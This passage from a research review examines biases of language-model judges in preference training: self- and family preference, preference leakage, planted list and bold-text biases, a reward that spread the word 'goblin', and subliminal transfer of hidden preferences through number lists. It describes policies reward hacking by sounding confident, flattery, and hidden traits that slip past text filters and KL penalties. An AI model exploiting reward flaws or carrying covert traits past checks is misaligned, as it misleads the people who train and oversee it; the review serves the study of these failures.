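Here $s$ is the human score, $a_j$ adjusts for how lenient or severe the judge is, and $k_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. Each bracket is 1 if its description is true and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is self-preference and $\lambda_j$ is family preference. With $a_j = 0$, $k_j = 0.8$ and $\gamma_j = 0.25$, an answer that humans score at 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

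This method depends on accurate human scores. Noise in them makes the estimate of $k_j$ too low, so the formula under-corrects for quality and part of a strong model's real advantage is counted in $\gamma_j$. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was modest after correction for chance, with an average alpha of 0.28.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided the need for a quality score by having every judge compare the same answers. Models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of families in both orders. Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of its comparisons that family $c$ wins when family $j$ is the judge, with a tie counting as half. The family preference of $f$ is

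$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a share of 0.620, and the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average. The difference, 0.076, is Qwen's family preference. All four judges saw the same answers, so subtracting cancels the effect of answer quality.

A more obvious calculation compares the shares that a single judge gives to different families. The Qwen judge gave the other families an average of 0.460, so this calculation puts its preference for its own family at 0.160. More than half of that comes from Qwen's answers being popular with every judge. For Yi, whose answers were the least popular, the same calculation gives −0.004, although the real preference is 0.076.

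The crossed design can show that a judge favors related models' answers more than other judges do, but not whether the other judges are right. Awuni and colleagues therefore collected human verdicts on some of the pairs. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the estimated preference.

### Which models favour themselves

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found self-preference in GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models' scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart on a scale with a maximum of 1, so a bias of that size could reverse their order.

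Noise in the human scores can't fully explain these results, although it would produce roughly this pattern of positive effects in strong models and a negative effect in a weak one. Llama 3 8B's negative effect came largely from its scores for faithfulness to the source text, on which the annotators saw little difference between models. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from other models.

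All four families in the crossed design had a positive family preference, averaging 6.7 percentage points: 8.4 for Gemma, 7.6 each for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The average may be an underestimate, because the judges changed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which removed any real preference on them from the result.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models. They used pairs of chat answers whose scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. For each judge, they measured how often it picked its own answer, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when both came from other models. A pick counted only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders. The last column of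 the table gives each judge's accuracy on pairs with a large difference in quality, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Picks own answer | Picks a given other answer | Difference | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60% | 42% | +18 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57% | 42% | +15 | 81% |
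| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 8% | −6 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 | 84% |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. An earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 was among these three, at +2, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

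The extreme figures may be misleading, because this method keeps the judge fixed and changes the writer, as the misleading calculation for Qwen did. If most judges like something about LongCat's answers that GPT-5 and Gemini don't reward, LongCat will seem to favour its own answers even though most judges would have made the same choice. Claude's negative figure could have the opposite cause. Having several judges compare the same pairs would settle this.

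Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. Self-preference in other experiments therefore probably depends a good deal on how the answers are written.

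### Small judges and large ones

Two of the 2025 studies seem to disagree about how a judge's size affects its preference for its own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the win rate each judge gave itself in chat with the win rate three strong models gave it. Qwen 2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and Qwen 2.5 14B by only 2.1, so they recommended larger judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger judges were more likely than smaller ones to pick their own answer when it was wrong.

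Guessing accounts for much of the disagreement. In the chat test, the opponent was Llama 3.1 70B, which nearly always writes a better answer than a model with half a billion parameters. Suppose the small model's answer is better 8% of the time. If it judges at random, it picks its own answer 50% of the time and seems to have a bias of 42 points, even though it has no preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the opponent's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the opponent's. A judge that picks the worse answer equally often in both cases is judging poorly but shows no self-preference, so they counted only the excess for the judge's own answers. The table shows their results, in percentage points, for Qwen 2.5 judges on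 the chat answers that Chen, Wang and colleagues used and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Chat: own inferior answer | Chat: excess | MMLU: own wrong answer | MMLU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | | |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 | | |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
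| 72B | | | 62.0 | 19.3 |

The smallest judge picked inferior answers half the time, whether they were its own or other models'. In chat, larger judges picked their own inferior answers less often, which made them look less biased. But the gap between that rate and their rate for other models' inferior answers was wider, so their measured self-preference was greater.

The same trend appeared in Llama judges on MMLU, where the excess rose from −12.6 points at 3 billion parameters to between 7 and 23 points at 70 billion. On mathematics, however, every Llama judge had a negative excess, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked their own inferior news summaries about 20 points less often than other models' inferior ones. Across all the tests, the control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

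The figures for large judges are less certain because large models make fewer mistakes. The MMLU result for Qwen 2.5 72B is based on only 50 questions. A large model's losing answer may also be better than the losing answers that replace it, in which case some of the excess is justified. Roytburg and colleagues checked this using only replacements from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

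Family preference shows no clear trend with the judge's size. In the crossed design, it averaged 6.7 points for judges with 27 to 72 billion parameters and 4.6 points for judges with 7 to 9 billion. When Awuni and colleagues reran the smaller judges without compressing their parameters, on about a third of the prompts, their average was 6.6 points.

Small judges therefore seem no more partial than large ones, and in the Qwen family they are less partial. This is only a modest advantage, since some small judges are impartial because they can't tell the answers apart. For example, Llama 3.2 3B, which scored zero in the table of recent models, was right on 51% of easy pairs and almost never picked the same answer in both orders.

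Having the judge reason first may not help with this bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. But a judge that reasons may simply make fewer mistakes of every kind. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and some Qwen judges became more partial. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ordinary chat model overrated itself by 2.6 points, while the two trained to reason overrated themselves by 4.8 and 0.6.

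### Recognition, familiarity and shared data

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognizes them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. Chae and colleagues tested the effect of authorship more directly by labelling each selection as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher out of 7 than those labelled as another model's. Who had actually made the selection made no difference. In a second test, on research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the same labels changed the overall score by about 0.2 points.

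Most training prompts don't name the author, so this effect is easy to avoid. It could matter when a program asks a model to review "your previous answer", but developers have little reason to word a judge's prompt that way.

Another explanation is familiarity, since a model gives higher probabilities to text like its own. In the crossed design, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for other answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds.

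That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference. Training two models on similar data could make one model's answers both more predictable to the other and closer to what the other learned to rate highly. A better test would make answers more or less predictable while keeping their quality the same.

Training data seems to affect self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations. The Llama model's self-preference fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and the Qwen model's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The two models probably wrote more alike afterwards, so each had less of a distinct style to favour.

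Rewriting the answers had a similar effect. When DeepSeek-V3 put both models' answers into the same lively style, the self-preference of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Some of this drop may have come from the rewriting bringing the answers closer in quality, which alone makes a judge that guesses look less biased.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models from different developers can also resemble each other. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. If they actually agree on 84%, they have half of the possible extra agreement:

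$$\frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Their measure of similarity also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. The result would be expected if a judge that makes a mistake accepts the same mistake in another model's answer. It also means that a judge's model family is only a rough guide to which models' answers it will overrate.

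They also found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels gained more when the two models knew different things. A policy may therefore learn more from a small judge whose mistakes differ from its own than from a somewhat better judge that makes the same mistakes. Such judges may become harder to find, because they found that models' mistakes were growing more alike as the models improved.

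### Preference leakage

If a judge favours text like its own, it should also favour a policy that has learned to write such text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three models that wrote the answers then compared the resulting policies.

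Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the policy trained on model $i$'s answers. For two models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - W_{ji}}{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own policy a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that policy 40%, the score is 20%. Each fraction compares two judges' opinions of the same policy, so a difference in quality between the policies doesn't by itself produce a high score.

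The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For Llama and Gemini they were 16.4% and 21.9%, and for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because if both overrated the same style, they would agree with each other and the bias wouldn't show up in the score.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral as the policy and the GPT and Gemini families as judges.

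| Source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative | 2.8% |

The second row matters for small judges because developers often train them on a larger model's outputs. A different name or developer doesn't make such a judge independent of the larger model.

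In these runs the policy imitated answers that the judge or its relatives had written. Li and colleagues also trained policies on judges' preference labels. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini each label pairs of answers, and trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to a policy winning about 53% of the time with the judge that had labeled its training data and 47% with the other judge. The experiment used only one pair of policies without repeated runs, and a version that only put example answers in the prompt scored −2.7%, so the true effect of the labels could be close to zero or well above 5%.

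Some effect of this kind is expected, because DPO is meant to make the policy write what its judge prefers. It becomes a problem if a developer then treats the same judge's approval as independent evidence of quality. In *Tulu 3*'s comparison of judges, the policy trained on Llama 3.1 405B's labels scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than the policies trained on GPT labels, even though AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge. Any leakage there was too small to put the GPT-trained policies ahead.

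Li and colleagues also asked the judges to identify answers from policies trained on the judges' own outputs, and their accuracy was around chance or below. A small text classifier was 82% accurate at telling which of three policies had written an answer, so the answers carried clear marks of their origin. The judges apparently responded to some of these marks without recognizing the source. Rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Removing distinctive wording reduced the score less.

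### Choosing a judge's family

The safest judge for evaluation is one unrelated to the models that supplied the training labels or answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for evaluation, but warns that some bias may remain because different developers' models learn from much the same text. Human ratings or checkable answers avoid this problem. Another option is a panel of judges from several families.

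If a developer has to use a related judge, a little human data can help. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, and measured how far GPT-4's errors favoured that model. Correcting the verdicts with a separate calibration set reduced the imbalance from 17.8 points to 7.3, but changing the prompt didn't help. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and then took the majority, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%.

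The best judge for labeling training data depends on which models wrote the answers. Many preference datasets mix answers from several models. A judge related to one of them will tend to prefer that model's answers, and the policy may learn that model's style along with anything useful. A judge unrelated to any of these models is better, or at least one unrelated to those that wrote most of the answers.

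When both answers in a pair come from the policy, a fixed bonus for the judge's own family goes to both and cancels. Familiarity doesn't cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more predictable to the judge than others. Suppose the judge adds $c \log \pi_J(y \mid x)$ to the true reward $r^*$, where $\pi_J$ is the probability the judge gives to the answer and $c$ is the strength of the bias. By the formula for the best policy, training then leads to

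$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_J(y \mid x)^{c/\beta}$$

If the judge is a copy of the starting policy, the last factor makes the policy's likely answers even more likely, which is the sharpening seen in self-rewarding loops. If the judge is a smaller model, the same factor shifts the policy towards text the smaller model would write. This is a possible drawback of using a small judge, even one that shows little self-preference in an ordinary test.

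A test on fixed answers can't measure how much harm this bias does in practice. The average family preference of 6.7 points corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$, a consistent bonus of 0.27 would multiply the odds of the favoured kind of answer by about 15, but only if the policy could already write both kinds and the bonus applied to its own answers as it did to other models'. If the policy writes in only one style, the same bias may have almost no effect.

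## Experiments that give the judge a known bias

Experimenters can test whether a judge's bias reaches the policy by giving the judge a known bias, training a policy with that judge, and looking for the bias in the policy's outputs. Visible biases, such as a preference for lists, pass to the policy easily. A judge can also pass on a preference that leaves no recognizable trace in the text it scores. The measured effects of these hidden preferences are mostly small and uneven, and with ordinary judge scores they have appeared only when the judge and the policy were built on the same model.

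### Lists and bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a formatting bias from the preference labels to the judge and then to the policy. They removed every answer with the format they were studying from a set of UltraFeedback preference pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected answer was otherwise the same. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on these sets and tested them on 200 pairs whose answers differed only in format.

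Without the added pairs, the reward model picked the answer with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% biased pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. The test favoured the bias, though, because the cleaned data had no examples of the format left to contradict the added pairs.

The reward models then labelled answers from a Llama 3 policy of the same size. The policy wrote five answers to each prompt and was then trained with DPO on the best and worst. Lists and bold text became more common, by an amount that depended on the planted bias. Both also became more common when the reward model had no planted bias, though it had almost no preference about lists in the paired test. Good answers may contain lists more often, in which case a judge that rewards some other quality can still make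 lists more common.

Zhang and colleagues also compared offline DPO with online DPO, which ran for three rounds with fresh answers, and with PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives. One round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000, and later rounds produced more. PPO also ended with more bias than offline DPO. We would expect these results if online training pushes the policy toward whatever the judge overrates, but part of the difference may come from other settings. Online DPO also replaced the reference model after each round, which let the policy move further from its starting point, and PPO used a KL coefficient a tenth as large.

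### Flattery and other biases in ordinary labels

Experiments that plant flattery need a careful baseline. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tied a phrase of agreement to correct answers, then trained a reward model and a policy on the resulting data. The paper reports that fine-tuning on the preferred answers had already taught the policy to use the phrase before any reinforcement learning. An experimenter who compared only the original model with the final one would wrongly attribute to the judge a habit that came mostly from imitation. Shapira and colleagues planted bias in several ways, so the link they found between reward gaps and drift does not rest on a single case.

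Judges also pick up such biases from ordinary labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

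The reward models' training labels showed the same bias, but less strongly. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, annotators preferred the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Lists were the least serious case, because people shown the rewritten answers liked lists about as much as the reward models did. The models and the people disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, where they differed on more than half of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so their experiment covers only the step from labels to judge.

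OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case that went all the way to a released product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. (OpenAI doesn't say whether a model judge produced the reward.)

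Answers written with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other answers. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which may explain why that model mentioned them too, despite never having the Nerdy personality. A judge's bias can therefore persist after the judge is no longer used if developers reuse the policy's answers as training data.

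### Correcting a visible bias

A developer can subtract a known bias from the reward, which in effect adds an opposite bias of known size. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this for length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens in an answer.

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training pushed the policy to exploit another flaw in the reward by sounding sure. Part of the change may have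 a simpler explanation, since a very short answer leaves less room to express doubts or work out the facts.

They also proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether such a correction worked. A correction that removes a bias, one that moves it elsewhere and one that lowers quality can all score the same on the fixed set, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in it. The differences appear only in the new answers the policy writes under the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out the two bad outcomes. To get that evidence, a developer has to use the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to select among many of a policy's answers, and then measure several habits at once.

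### A favourite animal and lists of numbers

The biases so far concern features a reader could see in the answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning. A model with a favourite animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on them came to favour the same animal. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested whether a judge can have this effect without writing any of the training text.

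The policy and the judge were both Qwen 2.5 7B. A system prompt gave the judge a favourite animal, while the policy had no special preference. The policy wrote five continuations of each list of numbers, and the experimenters measured how much the system prompt changed the probability the judge gave to each continuation. The continuation with the largest increase became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. DPO then trained the policy on 30,000 such pairs.

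As a control, a second copy of the policy was trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. DPO on number lists might change which animals a model chooses for reasons unrelated to the judge, but such a change should be similar in both copies, so a difference between them has to come from the direction of the labels or from chance. A third copy was trained on labels from a judge with no favourite animal. The trained policies then answered 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The table shows the change in the probability of choosing the judge's favourite, in percentage points relative to the third copy.

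| Judge's favourite | Judge's labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The labels moved the policy in the expected direction both ways round for cats and lions, but had almost no effect for pandas. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone gave much smaller differences of 1.2 to 2.3 points. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect with supervised fine-tuning but weakened it with DPO, where the differences fell to 8.2, 9.6 and 0.2 points.

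Magistrali and colleagues describe each pair's label as carrying one bit. But the judge's scores also decided which two of the five continuations formed the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst from five, so each pair could carry up to 4.3 bits. The published margins of error reflect variation across the 50 question wordings but not across repeated training runs, which matters because the effect differs so much from one animal to the next.

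The method also differs from ordinary judging, because comparing the judge with and without its system prompt isolates the effect of the prompt. When the experimenters used a more ordinary judge, which read two lists and picked one, the effect disappeared or reversed. They compared a policy trained on this judge's labels with one trained on the same labels swapped. The first policy favoured the animal more than the second on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, whereas successful transfer would give well over 50%. A judge fine-tuned to have the preference did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

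### Hidden preferences in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test, training for 80 steps with a standard GRPO recipe. The policies, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B, wrote lists of either invented words or numbers, under rules that excluded the names of the animals being tested. The judge was a copy of the policy's original model, given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the whole list.

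Kim and Choi combined two policies, two kinds of list, two kinds of judge and six pairs of animals into 48 settings, then dropped two because the policy broke the list rules too often. In the other 46, they ran training in pairs. Both runs in a pair started from the same policy and used the same prompts, but one judge preferred, say, sloths and the other lemurs. This pairing was essential because GRPO on lists changes a policy's animal preferences whichever animal the judge prefers, and that shared change varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part that depended on the judge.

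In 17 settings the policy moved towards its judge's animal enough to pass at a 5% false-discovery rate, at which about one in 20 positive results should be false. An eighteenth setting narrowly missed this threshold but met Kim and Choi's looser one. Six of the 18 used only numbers. The overall result looks real, because when Kim and Choi ran further pairs in 35 settings, those pairs alone showed a shift towards the judge's animal in 27 of them.

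The shifts were small, however. In the 18 settings, the odds of one animal's name over the other differed between the two runs by roughly 2% to 18%. If one policy chose evenly between two animals, the other would choose its judge's favourite 50.5% to 54% of the time. This assumes that the model's answers follow these odds, which they seldom did. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 settings and saw a change in two, and in one of those the underlying shift had not passed the test. Neither change was distinguishable from chance after correction for the number of tests.

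A further experiment gives good evidence that the judge's preference caused the shift. Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the difference between them. When they removed the difference, the policy changed as much overall and followed the list rules as well as before, but the shift towards the judge's animal disappeared in both settings they tried. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so a developer can't prevent the shift by hiding the exact scores from the policy.

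### Four stages

The theory of visible bias does not predict any of this. Shapira and colleagues showed that, for a weakly trained policy, the change in a habit is approximately the habit's covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. No list of numbers shows a fondness for sloths, so the covariance is zero. But the theory assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. In a real network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so making one list of numbers more likely also slightly changes what the model says about animals.

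Kim and Choi wrote this side effect into the formula for a single training step. Let $S$ be half the difference between the two runs' shifts in preference. Then, to a first approximation,

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(c_i)\, k(c_i)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum runs over the lists $c_i$ in that step. The number $d(c_i)$ is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give the list. The number $k(c_i)$ measures how much a small step that makes the list more likely also moves the policy towards the first judge's animal. Because $d$ averages zero within each group of lists, the sum is proportional to the covariance of $d$ and $k$.

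Suppose there are only two lists, and the sloth judge prefers the first by 0.1 and dislikes the second by 0.1. If their side effects are 2 and −1, the sum is 0.1 × 2 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.3, and the policy moves towards sloths. If both side effects are 2, the sum is zero, even though the judges disagree just as much. If they are −1 and 2, the sum is −0.3, and the policy moves away from sloths. Which of these happens depends on the policy, not the judge, because the side effects are properties of the policy.

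From this, Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail.

1. **Emission.** The judge's preference has to affect its scores. It did so clearly in 45 of the 46 settings. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal in the prompt also biased the judge towards larger or smaller numbers. Telling the judge to hate the animal instead of loving it mostly left the number bias in place, so the cause seems to be the word's presence in the prompt more than any liking for the animal.

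2. **Absorption.** The lists that the judge favours have to be ones whose side effects point towards the animal. Measured before training, this correlated at about 0.49 with the final shift across 35 settings. It could mislead badly in a single case. The setting with the strongest absorption, a correlation of 0.42 between $d$ and $k$, had a shift of almost zero.

3. **Transfer.** The small pushes have to add up over 80 steps. The policy changes as it trains, and so do its lists and their side effects. In some settings, the alignment between judge and policy reversed partway through.

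4. **Behaviour.** The shift has to reach words that the model would really use in an answer. In one setting, the policy became more likely to write the animal's name in the test sentences but not in the capitalized singular form with which it usually began a direct answer, so its choices didn't change.

The bias was only partly "hidden", because the judges' scores followed features of the text, such as letters and the size of numbers, that a statistical test can detect. But a person reading the lists would have no reason to connect them with an animal, and a filter that searches for the animal's name would find nothing.

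### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the test with judges whose system prompts expressed a liking for being rude, harsh or persuasive. Each was paired with a judge whose prompt favored the opposite or a neutral manner. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi ran 40 pairs of runs in each of 12 settings. The table gives the average shift at the end of training divided by its standard deviation across pairs. An asterisk marks results that passed the statistical test, and a negative number means the policy moved away from its judge's preference.

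| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.57* |
| Harsh | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.95* | 0.62* |
| Persuasive | 0.10 | 0.51* | 0.42* | −0.41* |

Four settings ended with a reliable shift towards the judge's preference and two with a reliable shift away from it. The three settings with the weakest absorption before training, all of which used Llama, showed no shift at any point. The other nine all first shifted the way absorption predicted, but some later changed direction. A developer could measure absorption before training to flag a risky combination of judge and policy, though a good result would not prove the combination safe.

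The figure of 0.95 for harshness measures how consistent the shift was across runs, not its size. The policy's implied choice between "harsh" and "gentle" as a description of itself moved by less than one percentage point, and the largest such change in the judge's direction across all settings was one point. These results show that a judge's scores on meaningless text can slightly change how a policy describes itself, which is worrying in principle. They don't show that the policy became rude, because the tests measured how it described its own manner and not how it treated users.

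### Judges built on a different model

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 settings when they replaced the judge with one built on the other small model, so that Qwen judged Llama and Llama judged Qwen. They also tried judges with 8 billion parameters from both families, and none of the 16 combinations they trained showed transfer, even when the judge and policy came from the same family.

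The preference affected these judges' scores about as much as before, but it made them favour different lists. On the same lists, its effect on their scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the scores of the policy's own model. Absorption therefore failed, and training had little to accumulate.

Failing to detect an effect this small is not strong evidence that it is absent, because the comparison of judges used eight pairs of runs per setting, while every established result with the original judges used at least 16. With all the settings pooled, the effect was clearly larger when judge and policy shared a model.

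Hidden preferences have also passed between models in other ways. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, and between Pythia and a model from another developer. In those experiments the second model learned from the first one's outputs or probabilities, which carry much more information than a score. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment closer to preference labelling. A one-billion-parameter model scored 740,000 existing preference pairs, and the experimenters used the scores to pick 25,000 that might encourage flattery or harmful behaviour. Compared with DPO on randomly selected pairs, DPO on these pairs strengthened the trait in every policy they tried, including policies built on other models.

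Those pairs were ordinary chat answers, so they may have contained weak signs of the trait that any model could learn from. This plausibly explains why the effect transferred between models when the effect in number lists did not. It also suggests that choosing which pairs to keep can matter as much as labelling them, and small models often do both.

### Visible and hidden bias compared

The visible channel is more serious than the hidden one, judged by the size of its effects. A few biased pairs in a thousand made a reward model choose lists more than three-quarters of the time, and one faulty reward nearly tripled a word's frequency in a widely used product. The largest hidden effect, the 13-point difference for cats and lions, came from a procedure that isolated the judge's preference from everything else in its scores. Kim and Choi estimate that with judges like theirs, at least 96% of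 a judge's effect would be the same whatever animal it preferred. When they left that common part in the reward, as a developer would, the shifts were at most a few points.

Their reward was also unusual, because a developer would normally ask the judge to rate an answer's quality. The closest test of an ordinary verdict was in Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, where a judge picked one of two lists. That judge mostly failed to transmit the preference. However, all these policies were small and trained only briefly, so the results give little idea of what a long run would do.

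The hidden channel is harder to guard against. A developer can count lists or goblins once somebody notices them, but reading the training text won't reveal a preference for sloths. The KL penalty doesn't help much either, because the policy hardly has to change from the reference model. A developer could compare policies trained with different judges, but only on traits that somebody thinks to test.

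Choosing a judge unrelated to the policy should reduce both hidden transfer and self-preference. But the most convenient judge is often an earlier checkpoint of the policy, and that is also the judge from which the policy most easily picks up hidden preferences.

Relatedness affects the two problems somewhat differently. Awuni and colleagues found family preference in judges that differed in size from the models they judged, but Kim and Choi found no hidden transfer from a larger judge in the policy's own family. A small judge from the same family might therefore favour the policy's style without passing on hidden preferences. This is untested, since both of Kim and Choi's same-family judges had several times as many parameters as the policy.

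## Tests of panels and confidence weights

A developer who has only small judges can try to improve their labels by giving more weight to the most confident ones or by having several judges vote. Both methods assume that mistakes show up as low confidence or as disagreement between judges. In published tests, policies trained on a small judge's most confident labels performed better than policies trained on all its labels. Neither method did much to correct mistakes that judges make confidently or share with each other.

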